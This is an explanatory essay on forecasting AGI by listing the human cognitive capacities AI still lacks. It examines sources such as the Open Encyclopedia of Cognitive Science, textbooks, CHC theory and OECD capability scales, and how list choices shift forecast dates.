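# Using Encyclopedias, Textbooks and Taxonomies of Cognition to List What AI Still Lacks

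## How a list of missing capacities is meant to support a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are usually about when machines will match people across some large body of mental work. Some forecasters start with a list of human mental capacities from cognitive science, mark the ones that AI systems still lack, and estimate how long each will take to arrive. A capacity is something a mind can do, such as remembering events or inferring causes, and a job or task usually draws on several. These forecasters often want to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Definitions of AGI vary, but many describe a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

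A forecaster might start with the contents page of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a free reference work from the MIT Press with 212 articles. Its topics include analogy, attention, causal reasoning, counterfactual thinking, intuitive physics, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), theory of mind (working out what other people believe and want) and time perception. The forecaster would cross out every capacity that current AI systems clearly have and ask how long the others will take. By this reasoning, AI will be able to do everything on the list once it gains the last missing capacity.

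*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) used a different list to make a dated forecast. It started from ten broad abilities that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Khoja, had turned into a scoring scheme in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). On that scheme, where 100% is the level of a well-educated adult, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%. Khoja and Hiscott set aside reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge, where models already did about as well as educated adults or better. They concluded that ordinary research and engineering would probably deliver six of the other seven abilities. They thought the seventh, long-term memory storage, which is the capacity to keep learning from new experience, needed a breakthrough. The article ends with Khoja's own estimate of a 50% chance that some company will have released a model scoring above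 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Most AI systems in such forecasts are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text, and now often images and sound, and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Pretraining, the first stage of making one, adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts a huge body of text well. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's attempts at tasks and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it act over many steps, for example by searching the web or operating a computer. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule.

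### The four steps and their assumptions

The method has four steps: listing human capacities, judging AI on each, estimating how each gap will close, and combining the estimates. The first two steps produce an inventory of capacities, each marked as present, partly present or missing in AI at a stated date.

Collecting assumes that the list holds every capacity that matters to the outcome and none that doesn't, and both parts of that assumption may be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their conception of intelligence is not exhaustive and that they deliberately left out bodily skill. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) listed ten cognitive faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and thought it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. Omitting a capacity that matters makes the forecast date too early, because the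 forecast allows no time for developing it, while including an irrelevant one makes the date too late.

Judging AI on each item assumes that a tester can examine one capacity at a time and that the test measures the capacity it names, which psychologists call construct validity. The tester must also decide what counts as having a capacity. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, recommended looking at what a system can accomplish and ignoring the mechanism, and Burnell and colleagues followed that rule. Tools make the rule hard to apply. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a test of its memory for historical events, the test measures only its ability to search. They still favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable.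 Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and treat search as a workaround that hides unreliable recall and the absence of any memory for experience. Two careful forecasters can therefore list different gaps for the same system.

Khoja and Hiscott sorted the gaps by the size of advance needed to close them: business-as-usual research and engineering; a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering; or a paradigm shift on the scale of pretrained transformers, the network design behind today's language models. For some gaps, they had scores from successive models to support the sorting. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. At that pace, models would gain the remaining 18 points in about ten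 months. The evidence on intuitive physics was much thinner. On IntPhys 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically plausible, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected business as usual to be enough, because general progress tends to improve many abilities together. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about AI progress as a whole and doesn't depend on a list of missing capacities.

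Combining the estimates requires a view of how the gaps relate. If work on all of them goes on side by side, the finishing date is the latest of the individual dates:

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If each gap can close only after the one before it, the waiting times add up instead. Correlation matters just as much. If seven gaps each have an 80% chance of closing by 2030 and are independent, the chance that all seven close by then is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. If a single advance would close them all, it is 80%. Khoja and Hiscott gave no rule for combining the gaps into a forecast. For an overall chance of 80%, seven independent gaps would each need a chance of about 97%. Even with the little slack that a 95% threshold allows, the estimate requires either that ordinary engineering is almost certain to succeed or that the gaps tend to close together.

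Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, worked out the full arithmetic for a narrower target, the date when AI outdoes the best engineers at the coding involved in AI research. Their gaps were features of the work, such as large codebases or the lack of ready-made feedback, rather than mental capacities, but the same procedure applies to both. They defined milestones so that each was strictly harder than the one before, estimated the months between them at the 2024 rate of progress, and added the months up. Their simulation treated the difficulties as positively correlated and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. They also included an entry for gaps nobody had thought of. Lifland's median for it was 5.5 months, while two professional forecasters from FutureSearch put it at 14.7. Adding the medians for all seven entries gives 42.5 months for Lifland and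 74.6 for the FutureSearch pair, a difference of more than two and a half years despite the shared list of gaps. The team released a revamped model in December 2025.

### Where the lists come from

A forecaster can take the items from an encyclopedia or textbook, from a taxonomy that psychologists derived from test scores, or from a list of the abilities that occupations require. Each source's purpose affects what it includes.

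Encyclopedias and textbooks cover what researchers discuss. The editors and advisers of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) picked topics from "timely to classic" and invited experts to write the articles, according to its *What is OECS?* page. The encyclopedia does not try to cover all of each discipline's core concepts, and it favours topics that no similar reference work treats. A capacity can therefore be missing from it for editorial reasons alone. Many of its entries are also not about capacities, such as those on the mind-body problem and on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a statistical technique.

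Taxonomies divide broad capacities into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted theirs from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived from correlations among people's test scores, so it comes with existing tests. Burnell and colleagues also divide their ten faculties into narrower abilities, but they compiled the list from research across psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which makes it more like a textbook.

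Occupational lists are based on the abilities people use at work. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, listed 52 abilities in 2021: 21 cognitive, 9 physical, 10 psychomotor (manipulating and controlling objects) and 12 sensory. The O*NET documentation says that analyzing abilities has traditionally been the most common technique for comparing jobs. For a forecaster interested in employment, such a list connects directly to paid work. But Morris and colleagues advised against requiring physical tasks for AGI, and a forecaster who follows their advice has to drop at least the 19 physical and psychomotor abilities, more than a third of the total, even though many jobs depend on them.

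Reference works can help forecasters notice missing capacities that they would overlook if they simply thought about what AI is bad at. Second Thoughts' 2025 essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that people who predict AI that can do anything a human can do rarely describe what humans do, and often have in mind only the abilities that are easy to measure. A reference work is broad enough to correct for that. The encyclopedia and O*NET were also written for other purposes, so their writers had little reason to choose items that make current AI look good or bad. This is less true of lists that researchers built expressly to assess AI. Such lists also include capacities so ordinary that few people would think to name them. For example, the taxonomy of Burnell and colleagues has an entry for prospective memory, the ability to remember a planned action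 when the cue for it comes, such as buying milk on reaching the store.

The essay also allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. Its author talked with people from AI labs, universities and companies and drew up a list of six missing capacities, including judgement, managing complexity, and learning and memory. The list left out vision and hearing, yet in October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 only 4 points out of 10 for visual processing. Their ten abilities include no separate entry for judgement in the sense of setting priorities and reconciling people's conflicting wishes. The largest gap on both lists involves memory. The Second Thoughts group expected learning and memory to be among the last barriers, and long-term memory storage was the only one of the ten abilities on which GPT-5 scored zero.

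The main alternative to using a list is to take a benchmark result that has risen steadily and extend the trend. Lifland and colleagues did this alongside their sum of gaps, using the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time skilled people need for them. Extending a trend requires one data series and a threshold at which to stop, while the list method requires many separate judgements. However, the trend omits any capacity that the benchmark doesn't test, which a list might include.

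### How a gap closes

A gap closes through scale when the missing capacity appears after developers use more computation, data and parameters with the same training method. It closes through an added method when the capacity appears after they make another kind of change, such as introducing reinforcement learning, giving the model tools or files for its notes, or training it on images. Some gaps do not close by the date in question.

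Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero for both visual and auditory processing because, as they tested it, it could handle neither images nor sound. GPT-5 could handle both and scored 4 for visual and 6 for auditory processing, out of 10 each, and that improvement required an added method. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether scale or method produced that gain, because companies tend to change both together and seldom publish the details.

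If scale is enough to close a gap, a forecaster can use planned spending on computation to estimate when it will close. If the gap needs an added method, the date depends on somebody finding one, which is hard to predict from the growth of computing power. Khoja and Hiscott's categories do not separate these two cases, because a bigger training run and a better-labelled set of audio recordings would both count as business as usual.

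A system may also do the work without the capacity by using other strengths to compensate. Hendrycks and colleagues call the results "capability contortions". Their leading example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Engineers load whole codebases into it to make up for the model's lack of lasting memory. In 2025 they argued that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. It may work well enough for shorter tasks. Whether the gap then counts as closed depends on whether the forecast is about minds or about the work a system can do.

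### Three questions for the evidence

A list of missing capacities may be incomplete. Lifland and colleagues guessed at how much time to add for unforeseen gaps, and this allowance made up 13% of Lifland's total months and 20% of the FutureSearch pair's. Old lists offer a better check on completeness, because later results can show what they left out.

The listed capacities may not be real or separable in a machine, because psychologists identified them by studying people. Khoja and Hiscott describe a test of one capacity that partly measured another. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a visual reasoning test in which the taker completes a pattern, and models did worse than most people when given the problems as images. When testers gave the top models the same problems as text, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and passed those of most people. The models seem to have had trouble seeing the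 puzzles, not reasoning about them, so an inventory based only on the image scores would have listed a gap in reasoning that was mostly a gap in perception.

A list of missing capacities supports a forecast only if lacking them limits what AI can do. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they expect a system with a score of 90% but no long-term memory storage to be badly impaired. Burnell and colleagues see good theoretical reasons to expect each faculty to matter in practice, but say that researchers have yet to demonstrate it. The essay from Second Thoughts opens with a quip that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend trip. A mathematician objected in the comments that a person who proved such a conjecture would have to show five of the essay's six missing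 capacities, though he allowed that AI might get there by a more brute-force route. The missing capacities would prevent AI from finding such a proof only if there is no brute-force route, and a forecaster can't tell from the list alone whether there is one.

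## Drawing up a list from an encyclopedia or a textbook

A forecaster who starts from a reference work has to decide which headings name capacities. A stored copy of the contents page of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives some idea of how much depends on that decision, although it lists only 153 of the encyclopedia's 212 articles. The copy has no articles under B, D, F, G, H, O, Q or R, and it stops at "Transformers".

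### Sorting the entries

In this example, a title counts as a capacity if it names something a person can do well or badly. The sorting is only an illustration, and someone else applying the same rule would classify some of the titles differently.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clear capacities | 42 | Analogy, Time Perception, Episodic Future Thinking |
| Borderline cases | 19 | Concepts, Consciousness, Play |
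| Theories, methods, research fields and features of language | 55 | Supervenience, Signal Detection Theory, Phonology |
| Social, cultural and developmental topics, including animals and differences between people | 26 | Parenting, Cultural Evolution, Autism |
| Technology | 11 | Transformers, Augmented Reality, Algorithmic Bias |

The 42 clear capacities are:

- attention, event cognition, interoception (sensing the body's internal state), mental imagery, music cognition, scene perception, smell, taste, time perception and touch
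- active learning, causal learning, imitation, language acquisition, motor learning, multi-representational learning (for example, from text and diagrams together), perceptual learning, social learning and statistical learning (picking up patterns in the environment)
- conversation, language, language production, literacy, metaphor, sentence processing and speech recognition
- analogy, categorization, causal reasoning, counterfactual thinking, creativity, episodic future thinking (imagining events in one's own future), intuitive physics, memory, numerical cognition and spatial cognition
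- action, introspection, metacognition, self-regulation, shared intentionality (pursuing a goal jointly with others) and theory of mind

27% of the titles are clearly capacities, or 40% if all the borderline cases count. Five of the 42 (interoception, motor learning, smell, taste and touch) depend on a body or sense organs, and a forecaster interested only in office work would probably drop them.

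The editors had no reason to separate capacities from other topics, so their groups mix the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Thematic Collections* page has 14 overlapping groups. "Social Cognition" includes both theory of mind and parenting. "Cognition" has 18 articles, one of them on cognitive variability, the way a person's performance fluctuates from moment to moment and day to day. The groups also differ in size, with 41 articles on language, 11 on learning and 3 on emotion. A forecaster who reported the share of entries that AI can handle would therefore give language a lot of weight, which would make systems built to process language look more capable than they are.

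### The borderline cases

The 19 borderline titles are ad hoc categories, affordances, common ground, compositionality, concepts, consciousness, cooperation, emotions, eye movements, inner speech, intellectual humility, intelligence, intuitive theories, morality, normativity, play, the self, self-consciousness and the sense of agency. Most name a thing, a state or a trait, but a forecaster could reword them as abilities. "Common ground", for example, is the knowledge that people in a conversation share, and a person can be good or bad at keeping track of it.

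Affordances are harder to reword. The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the term for what an animal's surroundings allow it to do, which he thought was what animals primarily perceive. For instance, a person sees a chair as something to sit on. The ability to perceive affordances could go on the list, but anyone who rejects Gibson's theory will think that object recognition and knowledge about chairs already cover it.

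Even for clear capacities, the articles' definitions affect what a forecaster will mark as missing. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Andonovski and Michaelian describe memory as a capacity that lets past experience shape an agent's behaviour. By that standard, a language model has memory if something earlier in a conversation changes its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for something narrower, the lasting storage of new experience. Shea's article defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts. A forecaster who took that literally would have to decide whether AI is conscious before saying whether it has concepts.

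Time perception is counted here as a clear case of a capacity, although Hoerl's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science introduces it as the name of a research topic. People do perceive which of two notes came first, and some do it better than others. Sensory substitution is listed under technology, although it sounds like a capacity of the brain, because its article opens with devices that let people use one sense in place of another.

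Some entries describe human weaknesses, such as speech errors and cognitive variability, that matter to psychologists but that AI doesn't need to acquire. A forecaster who crossed out what AI has and treated everything else as a gap would mistake a few of AI's advantages for gaps.

The 26 social and developmental topics may also be relevant. AI100's *SQ4. How much have we progressed in understanding the key mysteries*, part of a 2021 report by a Stanford-based panel, argues that intelligence belongs to groups as well as individuals. According to the panel, how well a group's members take turns, or how empathetic they are, predicts the group's performance better than their IQs do. If that is right, "collective intelligence" belongs in a forecast about teams of AI agents, even though it isn't an ability of a single mind.

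### Gaps that depend on the edition

Because some letters are missing, the list above includes smell, taste and touch but leaves out hearing, visual memory and visual search, although the encyclopedia has articles on all three. A copy on the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's test site fills in the letter D and adds 11 titles in all, including deductive reasoning and perceptual constancy (seeing an object's size or colour as stable when the light or the distance changes). Together the two copies contain 164 titles.

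A forecaster with the complete contents page would avoid this problem but would still be limited to the articles published so far. Daily Nous' *New(ish): Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2025) reported about 80 articles in February 2025, six months after the official launch. If 27% of articles are clear capacities, as in the sample, the encyclopedia covered about 22 capacities then and covers about 58 now, with 212 articles. Because the encyclopedia is growing, someone who repeated the exercise each year could find more missing capacities every time, even while AI was improving quickly. Forecasters should therefore keep a dated copy and judge later systems against it.

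### What other reference works would add

*Cognitive Psychology* (Eysenck and Keane, 2020), a standard textbook of 980 pages, has 16 chapters. The first covers research methods, the next 13 cover vision, attention, memory, language, problem solving, judgement and reasoning, and the last two cover emotion and consciousness. Because the middle 13 are mainly about capacities, this contents page needs much less sorting than the encyclopedia's. It still includes some human weaknesses further down, such as forgetting, cognitive biases and change blindness (failing to notice that something in view has changed).

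The two works leave out different things. The textbook has one chapter on problem solving and expertise, one on judgement and decision-making, and one on reasoning. Neither copy of the encyclopedia's contents page lists a title on problem solving, expertise or decision-making. This may be because the editors preferred topics that lack a similar reference work, and every cognitive psychology textbook covers these three. The omissions are serious for a forecaster, because much skilled work consists of solving problems and making decisions.

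The textbook has no chapter or section heading for theory of mind, counterfactual thinking, metacognition, creativity, intuitive physics, time perception, imitation or social learning. Its 980 pages probably touch on some of these, but a forecaster working from the headings would miss them. Most of the book is about what an individual adult does with words and images. Combining the two sources would fill many of the gaps, but not all. The AI100 panel says that empathy and storytelling are as important to human problem-solving as what IQ tests measure, and neither is a heading in the textbook or in the two copies of the contents page.

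Older encyclopedias don't make the job easier. The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences, which the Open Encyclopedia succeeds, had 471 articles in 1999, more than twice as many as its successor has now. Cooper's (1999) review, *The mind in its own place*, notes that some of the articles were biographies of leading researchers. The encyclopedia had an article on the history of cortical localisation (assigning functions to areas of the brain's outer layer) but none on cortical localisation itself. Cooper also found no pointer to subitising, the ability to see at a glance exactly how many objects are in a small group. Another review, Metapsychology's *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, mentions three consecutive entries, on mobile robots, modal logic and modelling neuropsychological deficits, none of which is a human capacity.

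Cooper also complained that every article was between 1,000 and 1,500 words long, which made minor topics look as important as large fields. An inventory that counts each title as one gap has the same problem, because it gives taste as much weight as language.

### Splitting and merging

A list's granularity, or how finely it divides capacities, can change the number of gaps even if the AI stays the same. Seven of the 42 clear capacities have "learning" in their titles: active, causal, motor, multi-representational, perceptual, social and statistical. It makes sense for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science to separate them, since learning to ride a bicycle and learning from other people raise different scientific questions. But suppose a forecaster thinks AI lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge or skills after training has ended, and therefore marks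 all seven as missing. The list then has 7 gaps out of 42, or 17%. If the forecaster merges the seven into one entry, it has 1 gap out of 36, or 3%.

Memory, by contrast, is a single entry among the encyclopedia's 42, while Eysenck and Keane spend three chapters on it. They have headings for at least six kinds: working memory (holding information in mind while using it), episodic memory (for events), semantic memory (for facts), non-declarative memory (such as skills and habits), autobiographical memory and prospective memory. Replacing the encyclopedia's one entry with these six would raise memory's share of the list from 2% to 13%. Textbooks also differ from one another. Gobet, Chassy and Bilalic (2011), in *Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, have one chapter on perception and two on memory, whereas Eysenck and Keane have three on each, counting the one on motion perception and action.

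The Cognitive Atlas, an online database of mental concepts and the tasks researchers use to study them, shows how finely a list can divide cognition. Its *Browse Concepts* page has 111 concepts under the letter A alone. Seven of them concern analogy, including analogical inference, analogical reasoning and analogical transfer, and thirteen begin with "attended", "attention" or "attentional". An AI system that was poor at analogy would have one gap on a list drawn from the encyclopedia and up to seven on a list drawn from the Atlas.

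Splitting learning into seven kinds affects the forecast date as well as the count. Suppose a forecaster gives learning a 90% chance of arriving by some year, then gives each of the seven kinds 90% instead and multiplies. The chance of having all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Multiplying assumes the seven are independent, but kinds of learning that share a mechanism would probably arrive together. Taking the latest of the seven estimated dates causes a similar distortion, because when the estimates are rough, the latest will usually be later than a single estimate for learning as a whole.

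A forecaster could make the forecast twice, once with a coarse list and once with a fine one, to see how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice of detail. Evidence on which abilities rise together across AI models would be a better guide to which entries to merge. Reference works can't provide that evidence, because their editors divide topics to suit readers and contributors.

### Are the categories real?

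Forecasters could avoid some of these choices if there were a correct list of the mind's parts. Cognitive scientists and philosophers disagree about whether there is one, a subject they call cognitive ontology. Klein (2024), in *Cognitive Ontology*, defines a cognitive ontology as the set of entities that a theory in the behavioural and cognitive sciences presupposes. For example, a theory that people read words by two routes, one through a mental dictionary and one through sound, presupposes two decoding processes.

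*What is a cognitive ontology, anyway?* (Janssen, Klein and Slors, 2017) considers several senses of the term, and Klein describes three. An ontology can be a proposal about which mental states and processes exist, a standard vocabulary for naming them, or an abstract view about what kinds of thing a theory may contain, such as innate modules or learned associations. A list of missing capacities is an ontology in the first sense, but it easily inherits problems from the second.

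One such problem is that researchers use the same name for different things. The Cognitive Atlas has separate entries for arousal, emotional arousal and physical arousal. *CoTOn*, by Ravenschlag, Löhnert and colleagues, presents a formal scheme for recording how theories conceive of the same cognitive concept differently. A forecaster could cross an ability off the list on the wrong evidence, for instance by counting a model's recall of facts from its training as "memory" when the entry refers to memory for events.

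Researchers also use different names for the same thing. The Atlas accepts a new term only if it isn't already listed, but it has entries for both "attention shift" and "attention shifting", and for "acoustic coding", "acoustic encoding", "auditory coding" and "auditory encoding". Some theories may draw fine distinctions between these terms, but more likely several are duplicates, and a forecaster who copied them all would count the same gap more than once.

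Klein's article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the dispute over brain data to a 2005 paper by Cathy Price and Karl Friston, who argued that psychologists' categories match brain activity poorly. Naming pictures, telling braille patterns apart and deciding whether words rhyme are different processes in any traditional theory, yet they activate the same brain regions. Conversely, what such theories treat as one process can activate very different regions in different cases.

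Some researchers concluded that the traditional categories are mostly wrong, and that psychology is like alchemy before chemistry. Russell Poldrack and his collaborators took this idea furthest and proposed rebuilding the categories from data. A milder response is to keep the existing categories that researchers can reliably tell apart using brain imaging. Michael Anderson argued that what a brain region does may depend on activity elsewhere in the brain, in which case looking for each region's function is the wrong approach.

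Critics of the radical view reply that there was never much reason to expect each capacity to have its own brain region. Steven Petersen and Julie Fiez pointed out in 1993 that the brain has no "tennis forehand area", since a forehand combines many simpler operations. Klein adds that other sciences don't find a simple match between levels either, and nor do people who study computers. A word processor, for example, has no separate part of the chip for spell-checking. This seems a strong reply. The imaging results show that psychologists' categories don't match brain regions one to one, but the categories may still be useful for describing what people can do.

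The imaging results matter less directly for AI, because a language model has no brain regions to match. They still weaken one reason for forecasting a separate date for each item on the list, namely that the items are separate parts of the human mind and so engineers might build them one at a time. If one mechanism takes part in picture naming, braille and rhyme, a single advance in AI might also deliver several items at once. Scans can't show whether it will, since two processes can use the same region in different ways.

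Klein also describes an argument that nobody can separate a list of capacities from a list of tasks. A researcher who thinks face recognition is a kind of object recognition will use different experiments from one who thinks it is a separate capacity, and so may end up with different categories. Eysenck and Keane put objects and faces in one chapter but give face recognition its own section. A tester who followed the chapter title could pass an AI system that recognised furniture but not faces.

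Perhaps there are several correct ways to divide the mind. Klein notes that biology has overlapping classifications that are all useful, and that many disputes in cognitive science might disappear if researchers accepted overlapping classifications there too. Forecasters could then choose whichever list suited their purpose. But they could no longer claim that AI has, say, 80% of human capacities, because the percentage would depend on the list as much as on the AI.

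### Useful without being real

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it corresponds to a real division in the world, as gold does. In The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Ontology*, Muhammad Ali Khalidi explains that he picked representative categories from cognitive science and examined whether each could be a natural kind. It makes sense to examine them one at a time, since some may be real and others not. Working memory, for example, is on many lists, but the philosopher Javier Gomez-Lavin argued in 2021 that it is not a natural kind.

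However, a forecaster may not need natural kinds. A tennis coach can rate players' forehands, predict from the ratings who will win, and estimate how long a beginner will take to develop a good one, although no part of the brain is dedicated to forehands. The coach needs a consistent way to rate the stroke and a dependable link between the rating and the result. Forecasters could use "problem solving" or "theory of mind" in the same way for AI, even if each turns out to be a loose collection of processes.

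This is a good defence of using psychologists' categories, but applying them to AI requires evidence about what the scores mean for AI systems. The coach's ratings work because the coach has watched many players, and psychologists likewise have long experience of what a high or low score means in a person. A forecaster needs to know, for example, whether an AI system's low score on some capacity predicted failure at a kind of work, and whether the failures stopped when the score rose.

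Past AI forecasts built entry by entry from an encyclopedia could supply some of that evidence, but none of the works cited here contains one. Khoja and Hiscott came closest, though the ten abilities they used already had tests, which the encyclopedia's entries lack.

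## Taxonomies of cognitive ability built for assessing AI

Encyclopedia headings come without tests, so researchers who wanted to measure AI against people drew up their own lists. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo listed 14 abilities for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* (2021). The OECD published its own nine indicators in June 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues followed with ten abilities in October 2025, and Burnell and colleagues with ten faculties in March 2026. Two of the four lists draw directly on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, so they share its strengths and weaknesses.

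### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

CHC theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on the correlations among people's scores on different tests. A correlation of 1 between two tests means a person's score on one exactly predicts their score on the other, and a correlation of 0 means it doesn't help predict the other score.

Suppose several thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, reading comprehension, mental rotation (picturing a shape from another angle) and paper folding (working out where the holes will be after someone folds, punches and unfolds a sheet). The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, as do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.3. Factor analysis is a statistical technique for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such a pattern.

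In this example, three uncorrelated factors are enough. A general factor that accounts for 30% of the variation in every test produces the correlations of 0.3. A verbal factor accounts for another 40% of the variation in the two verbal tests, and a spatial factor does the same for the spatial pair, which brings the correlation within each pair up to 0.7:

0.3 (general) + 0.4 (verbal or spatial) = 0.7

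The remaining 30% of the variation is specific to each test or comes from luck. The general factor might be a single mental resource or many small ones that all four tests happen to use, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

Psychologists have been doing this with much larger collections of tests for over a century, and CHC theory combines their results into three layers. The bottom layer contains many narrow abilities, such as induction and associative memory. The middle layer contains broad abilities. Hernández-Orallo describes a version with ten: fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge), quantitative reasoning, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed, and reaction or decision speed. The top layer is the general factor. Hendrycks and colleagues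 call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and say that by the 2000s almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed it, at least implicitly.

However, the factors describe how people differ from one another. If every healthy adult has a capacity, scores on a test of it hardly vary and factor analysis has nothing to work with. The formula for the correlation between tests X and Y makes this clear:

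r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X × σ_Y)

Here cov(X, Y), the covariance, measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together, and each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how spread out one set is. If everybody gets full marks on test X, then σ_X and the covariance are both zero and the correlation is undefined. For instance, all adults know that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. They would all get the same score on a test of that knowledge, so no factor would represent it, but a household robot that lacked it would lose track of objects when they were out of sight.

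The groupings may not apply to machines either. Hernández-Orallo warns that essentially different capacities can be grouped into one human ability just because they are correlated in our species, while similar ones can be separated because they depend on different genes or parts of the brain. He points out that computers were superhuman at chess by the late 1990s but took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, a seemingly similar board game, using a completely different approach.

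### Fourteen abilities for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo therefore used a taxonomy that he and Karina Vold had compiled in 2019 from five lists. One came from human psychology, including CHC theory's broad abilities, one from research on animal cognition, and one from the main areas of AI research. The other two were a set of competencies that researchers had proposed for AGI and a set of events for a proposed AI contest. Hernández-Orallo and Vold matched up the synonyms and kept two abilities apart if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. The result was:

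- visual processing, auditory processing, and attention and search
- sensorimotor interaction (perceiving and manipulating things) and navigation
- memory, and conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning, and planning, decision-making and acting
- comprehension and expression, and communication
- emotion and self-control, mind modelling and social interaction, and metacognition

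This rule suits AI better than human correlations do because it accounts for possible machines as well as existing people. For example, it lists generalising from examples separately from logical deduction, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues group induction and deduction under on-the-spot reasoning.

But the two researchers also wanted a manageable number of abilities, and they didn't apply the rule strictly. Their one memory entry covers both long-term memory in general and memory for events. The rule would put recalling facts and storing new experiences in separate entries, since GPT-5 could do the first but not the second. Speed is missing from the 14 because Hernández-Orallo regards it as a statistical factor rather than a proper ability.

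### The OECD's nine indicators

The OECD wanted policymakers to be able to compare AI with the abilities people use at work. Its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built a five-level scale for each of nine areas, and 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI can do everything people can do in that area. On the manipulation scale, for example, a robot at level 1 can move cereal boxes from places it has been taught. At level 2 it can put away toy blocks, at level 3 set a table, at level 4 unload a dishwasher and at level 5 help someone get dressed.

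The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives the experts' ratings as of November 2024, when the newest language models they considered were OpenAI's GPT-4o and a preview of its o1 reasoning model.

| Indicator | Level, November 2024 | Main weaknesses at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Analytical reasoning, invented facts, no learning during use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models had no body or sense of identity and perceived few social cues |
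| Problem solving | 2 | Language models were unreliable on problems described in everyday language |
| Creativity | 3 | No intentions of its own, little self-assessment |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Evaluating its own knowledge, handling unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects to recognise |
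| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered or changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Multi-step tasks, reliable collaboration with people |

The OECD cautions that the ratings cluster at levels 2 and 3 as an indirect result of how it built the scales. The experts used the lower levels for what AI had already achieved and the upper levels for what remained, so the ratings were bound to fall near the middle. They are not evidence that AI was about halfway to human level in everything. The levels are also not equal steps. Going from 3 to 4 may take much longer than going from 2 to 3 did, so a forecaster can't extrapolate from one to the other.

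The nine ratings describe the best system in each area, not any single system. The level 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while the OECD put typical language models at level 2. The level 2 for problem solving reflects conventional planning software; the OECD placed language models closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for AGI, but nine specialised systems could reach that benchmark between them without anyone having built a general one.

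The evidence behind the ratings was uneven. For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found three at level 4 and none at level 5. For metacognition, they used three existing sets of test questions and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had no comparable measurements for knowledge, learning and memory, so they inferred from each system's design what it could store and learn. The ratings rest on expert judgement where tests were missing. The experts also rated the same weakness differently on different scales. The OECD points out that they expected language models to stop inventing facts at level 5 for knowledge, but expected critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related ability, at level 3 for metacognition. A forecaster who treated each scale as a separate gap would count this problem more than once and predict several different dates for solving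 it.

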